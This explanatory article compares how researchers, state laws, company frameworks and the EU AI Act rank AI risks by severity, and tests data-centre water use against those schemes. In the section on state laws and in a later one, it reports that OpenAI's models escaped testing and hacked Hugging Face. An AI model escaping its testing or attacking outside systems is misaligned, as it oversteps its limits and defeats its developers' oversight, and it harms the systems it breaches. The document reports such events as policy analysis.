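# Ranking AI Risks by Severity, and Where Water Use Fits

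## What does it mean to rank AI risks by severity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risks are possible harms from building and using AI systems. They range from everyday problems, such as students plagiarising with a chatbot, to extreme ones, such as a pandemic started by a bioweapon made with AI's help. They also include the water and electricity that data centres use to run AI. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a database of such risks that has since grown to 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks.

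Nobody can work on 1,725 risks at once, so governments, companies and researchers rank them. Systematic attempts are few and recent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks with one another, and notes that most earlier surveys asked experts how dangerous AI was as a whole. The "worst" risk can mean several things, so two people with the same facts can produce different rankings because they measured different quantities.

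### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, exposure and harm. A hazard is something that could cause harm, meaning actual injury or damage, but it does so only when someone or something is exposed to it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a robotics paper, takes these distinctions from ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery safety. For example, a hot surface is a hazard, a person within reach of it is in a hazardous situation, and a burn is the harm.

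Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Risk also includes likelihood, the chance that the harm happens. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, has almost the same definition in its glossary.

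Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the distinction between hazard and risk to a language model. Her example of a hazard is biased text that harms some groups more than others. To assess the risk, she rates the severity as "critical", because incitement or discrimination could injure several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

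Expected harm combines severity and likelihood into one number. It is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its likelihood. For example, a town might worry about an old dam and a dangerous road junction. In any year, the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking, which would kill 5,000 people. The junction kills either four or eight people each year, with equal probability.

| Hazard | Worst outcome | Calculation | Expected deaths per year |
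|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 5,000 deaths | 0.001 × 5,000 | 5 |
| Junction | 8 deaths | (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 8) | 6 |

The dam ranks far above the junction by severity but slightly below it by expected harm. If the engineers have misjudged the dam and its true chance of breaking is 1 in 500, its expected harm doubles to ten deaths and it ranks first on both measures. Rankings of AI risks have the same problem, because the most severe outcomes on the list have never happened and their probabilities rest on judgment.

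ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, recommends ranking risks by expected harm, which is impact weighted by likelihood. It is not always clear which quantity a published ranking uses. Saeri and colleagues had experts spread probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and averaged these into a severity score for each risk, so the score already includes likelihood. Readers cannot convert the score into deaths or dollars because the levels differ greatly in width. For physical harm, "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties, while "severe" goes up to a million deaths.

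### Kinds and degrees

Much of the literature on AI risk sorts harms by kind without estimating how large they are. Slattery and colleagues, for example, use two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy groups harms under seven headings, such as misinformation or privacy and security, with 24 subdivisions.

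A risk's place in such a scheme does not show how large the risk is. The heading for malicious actors and misuse covers both plagiarism with AI and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because in both cases a person misuses the technology. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and they call for later work to do so. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for auditors, describes the repository as a map of the territory that does not show how to measure any one risk. Khlaaf had similarly complained that earlier catalogues of machine-learning harms left out the probability of each harm and its consequences in a particular setting.

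Counting how often a risk appears in the lists does not show how severe it is either. Only 3% of the frameworks in the repository mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from many AI systems interacting. Those percentages measure how much attention the risks have received. Slattery and colleagues treat them as possible gaps in coverage, not as evidence that the risks are small.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three kinds: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions include both a chatbot that invents facts and a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In the report, "systemic" describes risks that come from wide use of AI across society and the economy, and doesn't indicate how severe they are. EU law defines the term by both kind and severity, since a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced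 general-purpose models (those able to do many different tasks) and have a significant impact on the EU market.

A tidier arrangement is to record cause and size separately, as *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, does. The causes are misuse by people, misalignment (roughly, AI behaviour that its makers did not intend) and systemic disruption. The sizes, in increasing order, are destructive (serious damage within one area or sector), catastrophic and existential. Any of these causes can lead to a catastrophic or existential outcome, so a risk's cause does not determine its size.

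### Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six cells, and probability can be added as a third dimension. Later writers have often reproduced or disputed this grid.

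| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills them or harms them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. For one person, a lifetime prison sentence counts as terminal. Endurable harms can still be severe. Bostrom classified a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it. He also classified moderate global warming as endurable but listed runaway warming among the possible causes of extinction, so environmental harm can fall into either category.

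The bottom-right cell holds existential risks, which Bostrom defined as risks that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could also qualify.

In 2013, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* expanded the grid, renaming intensity "severity" and adding a column for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair or global warming of 0.01 °C. That warming would affect everyone on Earth and still be trivial, so reach alone does not make a harm serious. The paper also added two rows, one for harms that last for many generations and one for harms that last for nearly all of them, and moved existential risk to the second. The example in existential risk's old cell is now a global tyranny that soon collapses.

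The extra rows make some risks hard to place. *A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticises a related version of the grid for putting space and time on one axis. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm extends in space, while "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts. The objection seems right, since an aquifer that farmers pump dry may hurt a single region for centuries and so could fit in two rows.

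Catastrophic risk is a wider and vaguer category than existential risk. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, finds no single precise definition of a global catastrophic risk, and thresholds range from a million deaths to a tenth of the world's population. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats existential risks as the subset of catastrophic risks from which nobody recovers.

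Bostrom illustrates the gap with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it.

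Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, assuming a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Hardly any ordinary risk involves an expected loss that large. But the result depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Someone who rejects either assumption, or who doubts that anyone can estimate a change of 10⁻⁸ in a probability, has reason to rank the same risks differently.

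### What else goes into a ranking

Bostrom's scheme includes the number of people affected, the depth of harm and its likelihood. Other frameworks add reversibility and speed. One earlier list of dimensions that Chin reviews includes reversibility, recurrence and timeframe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which he also reviews, covers whether a harm moves fast, whether it cascades, and whether anyone can undo it. These dimensions affect how much opportunity people have to respond. Societies learned to manage fires and car accidents by trial and error, which works only when harms are small enough to survive and slow enough to study.

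The remaining dimension is how much AI adds to a harm that would occur anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase a model causes beyond the risk from existing models and other technologies. Researchers can estimate it with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet, for instance. If 4 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 6 in 100 could with a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal contribution would be 2 in 100.

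A risk's rank can depend on how someone combines the dimensions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. According to the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable" to get priority. "Net new" is a test of marginal risk. The final condition excludes any harm that is both gradual and repairable, however large its total, so it counts against some accumulative risks, which build up from many smaller harms. OpenAI chose these criteria to decide which capabilities to prepare for, so a risk that fails them may still matter a good deal for other purposes.

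Severity rankings also depend on values. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a scale with ten areas of harm, none of which directly covered animals or AI systems, and the experts found it hard to use for rating risks to AI welfare. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein accepts that people with different values will assign different severities, and expects better results if different groups concentrate on different risks. Sohl-Dickstein's criteria also include cascading consequences, meaning whether a harm would damage the institutions needed to deal with the next one.

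### Three reasons for calling a worry silly

People who call a worry about AI silly may think that the proposed mechanism is wrong, that the harm is real but small, or that the harm is real but not specific to AI. Each of these objections needs different evidence.

Showing that a mechanism is false requires knowing how the thing works. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because, given what was known then, there was some probability that it would happen. He later warned that when an analysis gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden mistake in the analysis may be much greater than that probability.

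Showing that a harm is small requires measuring it and comparing it with something else. The choice of comparison matters because a loss that is negligible in a world total may still be devastating for one town.

If a harm is not unique to AI, assessing AI's contribution requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what would happen without AI. Fraud is far older than chatbots, so the useful evidence is how much fraud, or the losses from it, have increased now that fraudsters have them. A small increase would be a good reason to leave the problem to general fraud law, though the fraud would be no less serious for its victims. People who conclude that the problem is minor because fraud is not new have not measured that increase.

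Water use is hard to rank because, although data centres consume water, people can reasonably disagree about how much harm this does in a given place and how much of that harm AI adds.

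## Where do laws and company policies set the bar for catastrophe?

A small number of documents define which risks officially count as catastrophic. Three American states have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the largest developers publish their own policies. Most of these documents define the worst harms by a number of casualties or a sum of money, and count only harms that AI causes in certain listed ways. The EU's AI Act sorts AI mainly by use, and treats the most powerful models separately. Data-centre water use falls outside almost all of these definitions, though often for reasons unrelated to how much harm it does.

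### American state laws

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

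- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A harm has to satisfy every part of the definition. An unsupervised model's attack on a hospital's computers would qualify if it seriously injured 60 patients. If a chatbot seriously harmed 60 people over a year by giving them bad medical advice, that wouldn't qualify, because there was no single incident and bad advice is not one of the listed causes.

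The law also excludes some risks. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that the public could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). This works as a test of marginal risk, since it removes harms to which the model adds little. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm.

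Legislators considered other figures before choosing 50 people. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the bar at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion alternative. The final law therefore covers some smaller disasters that the draft would have left out.

SB 53 requires large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't ban models that pose such risks, and the developers decide which capabilities would be dangerous enough to matter. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bar for a report is much lower than the bar for a catastrophe, because a loss of control that injures one person is enough.

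New York's law is nearly the same as California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the law's earlier term with "catastrophic risk" as California defines it. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same casualty and property thresholds, single-incident condition and causes. It also states that a fall in share value does not count as damage, so a cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $1 billion would not reach the threshold through that loss alone.

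Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in the other two laws. The main difference is that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The firm thinks the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models across the country.

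These definitions may change as evidence accumulates. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policies, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier developer and frontier model each year, starting by January 2027. The law doesn't require the review to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department won't necessarily consider adding a new cause of harm to the list.

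In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such an escape fits the law's third cause, evading control, but it would count as a catastrophe under the law only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage.

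### Company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar than the state laws. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's bar is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times in dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser risks.

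OpenAI most closely monitors three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, based on what a model can do rather than how many people it might kill. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

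In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI still used the Critical threshold on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet that threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

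The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a similar scale of harm. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The definition covered only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic has revised the policy several times. By 2025, its working thresholds described capabilities, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

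Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets its thresholds by capability. The September 2025 version defines "critical capability levels" as points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control. It doesn't define severe harm by a fixed number of deaths or dollar amount, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

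| Framework | People | Money | Single incident? | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same | Same, excluding falls in share value | Yes | Same |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No, but harm must be immediate or irremediable | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
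| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 definition | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | No | Large-scale devastation that a model directly causes |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | No figure | No figure | No | Weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research; loss of control |

OpenAI also sets a higher threshold for financial damage, relative to casualties, than California does. California's figures work out at $20 million of damage per casualty ($1 billion divided by 50), while the lowest reading of OpenAI's gives $100 million ($200 billion divided by 2,000). In both documents, either figure alone is enough to meet the threshold, so these ratios aren't prices for a life.

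Company risk lists have changed over time, and OpenAI's treatment of manipulation, a diffuse harm, is one example. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The new document had to match legal requirements, and European rules list manipulation, so its inclusion doesn't necessarily mean the risk had grown.

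### The EU's tiers and systemic risk

The European Commission usually explains the AI Act as a pyramid with four tiers, and an AI system's tier depends mostly on what people use it for. The Act sets no general threshold in deaths or dollars.

| Tier | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Ban |
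| High risk | Screening job applicants; safety components in the supply of water or electricity | Risk management, human oversight and other requirements |
| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | No specific new duties |

The Act assigns an AI system to a risk tier based on what it decides or controls, regardless of the water or other resources it uses. A system that works as a safety component in a town's water supply is high-risk because a failure could endanger people, but a chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because its data centre draws on the same supply.

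Elsewhere, the Act defines a "serious incident" to include an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to the environment. If an AI system controlling a chemical plant failed and poisoned a river, that could qualify. Routine cooling would be hard to fit into this definition, because the water evaporates when everything is working as intended.

Systemic risk is a separate concept and applies only to general-purpose models. A systemic risk has to be specific to what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities", which set the most advanced models apart. Its impact on the EU market can come from the models' reach or from their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that people build on the models.

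The EU starts from computing power to decide which models these rules cover. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ that the American state laws use. Legislators used this number as a proxy for capability. It is somewhat related to resource use, because more computing generally means more electricity and cooling, but a developer could halve the water used in training without changing the model's legal status.

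The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the definition into a list. It is voluntary, and a company can sign it to help show that it complies with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The Code's appendix lists the environment, the welfare of non-human beings, economic security and democratic processes among the examples for companies to consider when they look for other systemic risks. A signatory must therefore consider environmental risk, but needs to assess it in full only if it concludes that the risk is systemic for its model.

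That conclusion would be hard to reach for water. A mediocre model on the same chips in the same building would need about as much cooling, so the harm is not obviously specific to advanced capabilities. One could argue otherwise from the Act's mention of reach, since hundreds of millions of people use the best models because they are capable, and that demand is one reason companies build more data centres. This argument has some force, but it makes capability an indirect cause of the water use, and the legal wording seems to require a closer link. The Act's duties to document energy use don't depend on this test.

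### Testing water use against OpenAI's criteria

The state laws exclude ordinary water use, regardless of the amount. Cooling a data centre does not involve a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control, so a resulting water shortage would fall outside the definition even if it killed 51 people. The law would apply if a model caused the same deaths by attacking a water utility's computers on its own.

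OpenAI's criteria are more useful for a detailed comparison because they state general properties that a risk must have. OpenAI tracks a category of capability if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria below. OpenAI wrote them for model capabilities, not resource use, but applying them to water use shows which of its features make it unlike the risks OpenAI tracks.

For a risk to count as **plausible**, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. A data centre in a dry region could draw water during a drought and leave farmers or households with less. It is hard to see how this would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because utilities can ration water, bring it in from elsewhere or cut off large customers long before that. Water use meets this criterion for local harm, but probably not for harm on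 OpenAI's scale.

Water use does not meet OpenAI's **measurable** criterion, which requires tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. No such test would work for water, because the same model can use very different amounts depending on the cooling system, the local climate and the source of electricity. Water use itself can be metered, which makes it easier to measure in the everyday sense than most of the risks that OpenAI tracks.

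A single data centre's effect on its neighbours almost certainly does not meet the **severe** criterion. If a town of 50,000 people had to replace its water supply at $10,000 per person, the bill would be $500 million. That would be ruinous for the town, but it would take 400 such towns to reach $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold. Whether the industry as a whole meets the criterion depends on how much water AI uses and where.

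The harm must be **net new**, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools that existed in about 2021 and without frontier AI. Of the five criteria, water use fails this one most clearly, because farms, factories, power stations and older data centres were draining rivers and aquifers long before then. Even if the extra demand is new, the type of harm already existed.

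Severe harm meets the **instantaneous or irremediable** criterion if people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Most harm from water use is gradual, and a company can often reduce it by changing the cooling system or switching to recycled wastewater. But when people pump too much groundwater, some aquifers compact and permanently lose part of their storage capacity. A data centre that contributed to this would meet the criterion because the loss is irremediable.

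| Criterion | Does data-centre water use meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes for local harm; probably not for severe harm |
| Measurable | The water is measurable, but no test of a model's capabilities would track it |
| Severe | No for a single site |
| Net new | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually no; yes if an aquifer is permanently damaged |

Water use fails the test as a whole because a Tracked Category has to meet every criterion, but the individual results matter more than the overall one. Failing "severe" is evidence that the harm is smaller than the ones OpenAI tracks. Failing "net new" shows only that AI is one cause among many, which wouldn't make a shortage less serious for a town whose wells had run dry. Water use fails "measurable" because that criterion was designed for testing models, while the harm comes from data centers.

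A risk can be extremely severe and still not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The company placed nuclear and radiological capabilities in its Research Categories, which are for areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet those criteria.

The usual safeguards also do little to reduce water use. OpenAI responds to a dangerous capability by restricting who can use it, watching for misuse and protecting the model from theft. These measures could stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen, but they don't change how a data centre is cooled. Someone who wants to reduce water use would do better to approach the utility or the planning authority.

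### The case for numbers

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds by capability, so they describe a hazard without estimating the risk. Experts from government, industry, academia and civil society met at Oxford in 2025 to discuss a more exact approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on the meeting and argues for sorting AI systems by expected harm.

In Caputo and colleagues' scheme, a risk manager estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be, then places the system in one of several tiers, ranging from something like "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Each tier has precautions set in advance. For example, they suggest that society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. If the precautions can't bring a system down to an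 acceptable tier, the company should not release it.

The nuclear and aviation industries already use quantitative risk estimates, and Caputo and colleagues give several reasons for AI companies to do the same. The estimates show whether a precaution makes a harm less likely or less severe. They let the public see how much risk companies are asking it to accept, and they would let a government add up the risk from all companies. Capability tests alone aren't enough. A test might miss a dangerous skill in a model with uneven abilities, and its result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Tests also leave out the people who might misuse the model and the defences they would face.

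Expected harm could also put slow, local harms on the same scale as sudden ones. Suppose a data centre has a 1 in 10 chance each year of operating through a drought in which its water use costs nearby farmers $20 million, and a new model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a cyberattack costing $200 billion. Both risks have an expected cost of $2 million a year. Only the cyberattack is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but ranking by expected cost alone would put both risks in the same tier.

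The two probabilities are not equally reliable, however, because hydrologists can estimate the 1 in 10 from records of past droughts, while the 1 in 100,000 would be close to a guess. Caputo and colleagues accept that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large. For those risks, they recommend describing a set of representative scenarios, or using capability tests if even that is impossible.

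They also concede that some harms may never fit a numerical scale. Damage to fundamental rights or to the quality of public information seems to them inherently qualitative. The severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Water use is easier to quantify than any of these, at least in its physical effects. A preference for quantitative tiers would therefore favour including it, although it might then rank in a low tier.

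Someone still has to decide where the tiers begin. Caputo and colleagues call this an important political question and note that, without regulation, AI companies make the decision. They suggest surveying the people affected, or inferring from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. A survey of people living beside a data centre might well produce a different line from a national survey.

### Harms without a clear event

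Critics argue that thresholds based on deaths and dollars leave out harms spread across many people or many years. If a chatbot makes a million users slightly worse informed, or a thousand data centres each lower a water table slightly, there may be no incident in which 50 people are hurt. A law that counts only harm from a single incident would then not cover these harms, however large the total.

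The commentator Zvi similarly objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Such a framework could miss diffuse, everyday harms such as water use. It could also miss unexpected dangers, since nobody can write a test for a danger that no one has thought of.

Defenders can reply that emergency measures need a clear trigger. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that period needs a starting point. OpenAI's framework can require the company to halt further development, which would be a drastic response to a slight worsening in a harmful trend. A regulator can also establish whether a particular model contributed to an identifiable event. A falling water table usually has many causes, and farmers, householders and the operators of several data centres could each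 blame the others.

This is a good reason to keep slow harms out of rules for emergencies, but not to leave them without rules. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) match the response to how a harm develops. They recommend quick containment for frequent and fast-spreading harms, and sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up over time. If a harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they say developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance. Their examples of gradual harm come from employment and education, but most water use would also fit that description.

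The reply also overstates how hard it is to find a trigger for a gradual harm. Under guidelines adopted in 2007, the US government declares a shortage on the lower Colorado River when it expects Lake Mead, the country's largest reservoir, to start the year at or below 1,075 feet above sea level. It first did so in 2021, after two decades of drought, and the declaration triggered automatic cuts in supply. The cuts didn't depend on a disaster or on settling which user was to blame. A similar rule could require data centres to cut their water use when a local aquifer or reservoir falls to a set level. Its threshold would have to be based on the water source, whereas the AI thresholds in these laws and policies are all based on the model or the damage it does.

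## Which lists of AI risks include environmental harm?

Most broad catalogues of AI risk include environmental harm, though fewer mention water. Lists of catastrophic risks mostly leave out both. The lists differ mainly because their compilers set out to collect different kinds of risk. Catalogues are usually much broader than the laws and company policies that set thresholds for catastrophe, which each cover only a handful of risks.

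### Broad catalogues

The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists environmental harm as subdomain 6.6, one of 24. The same domain covers inequality, the concentration of power, competition between AI developers and weak regulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public page, lists examples of environmental harm that include data centres' energy consumption and the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware. The page doesn't mention water, but it introduces its examples with "such as", so the subdomain could include water use.

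In practice, people do include water under category 6.6 of the MIT list. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the MIT categories to sort what companies have published. Under 6.6, it quotes the Chinese technology company Baidu on energy and the software company Salesforce on energy, emissions and water. One of the experts who rated the MIT categories for Saeri and colleagues also raised the water that cools servers under this category.

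The absence of the word "water" from subdomain 6.6 could still matter, because Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product's design. A team could tick off 6.6 after estimating its carbon emissions, without checking where its data centre gets its water.

The repository doesn't show clearly how many frameworks include environmental harm. Slattery and colleagues found the socioeconomic and environmental domain in more than 75% of the documents, but a document that covers unemployment and not environmental harm would count towards that figure. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a typical subdomain is missing from two-thirds of frameworks, and it is not unusual for one to leave out environmental harm. The repository also excludes documents about a single kind of risk, such as a paper on data-centre water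 use, because its purpose is to compare general classifications.

In December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*. It describes 21 risks in six areas, the last of which, "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms", includes energy use, carbon emissions and the fresh water needed to cool data centres. Slattery and colleagues later adapted a revised version of this taxonomy for the MIT repository. Its six areas correspond closely to the first six MIT domains, and MIT added a seventh on the safety and failures of AI systems. The position of environmental harm in the repository therefore comes partly from the earlier taxonomy and shouldn't be read as a ranking.

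In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a profile to help organisations apply its general AI risk management framework to generative AI. The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "environmental impacts", meaning the effects of heavy computing on ecosystems. NIST's description of this risk concentrates on carbon, citing an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. A suggested action later in the profile is to measure or estimate the energy and water that models consume. NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, so the order, with chemical and biological weapons first and environmental impacts fifth, doesn't indicate their severity.

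*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) addresses water most explicitly. It divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms. The environmental type includes biodiversity loss, carbon emissions, electronic waste and "excessive water consumption". The working group of more than 25 volunteers drew on a public database of over 1,500 incidents and issues, and aimed to describe harms in terms the general public could use.

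Abercrombie and colleagues define excessive water consumption by its result as well as its amount. The water use, for cooling data centres or other purposes, must lead to restrictions or shortages for local communities or businesses. A large data centre beside a plentiful river might therefore cause no such harm, while a smaller one in a dry town might. People who apply the taxonomy to an incident also mark each harm as actual or potential, depending on whether public sources state that it has happened. These distinctions make the taxonomy more useful for judging a particular data centre than a heading that covers all environmental harm.

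However, the taxonomy has no scale of severity. Human extinction appears only as an example under "loss of life", which is one of 69 specific harms and is at the same level as excessive water consumption. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that an oversimplified taxonomy can mislead people about how severe a harm is.

They also compared their taxonomy with eight others and found environmental harm in only three: one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one from Microsoft, and an academic survey of the social harms of algorithms. Seven of the eight included psychological harm. Only harms to reputation and to personal autonomy appeared as rarely as environmental harm.

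AI Impacts' *List of possible risks from AI* (2023) includes the environmental harm from data centres' electricity and water use under "Miscellaneous". AI Impacts, a research group, compiled the list to record worries about AI other than existential risk. Many came from replies to a social media post by the researcher Katja Grace. The group sorted them by topic, with headings such as misinformation, bias and employment, and water use didn't fit under any of these. "Miscellaneous" also includes attacks on infrastructure that AI controls, which could be very serious, so the heading doesn't imply that the environmental harm is trivial.

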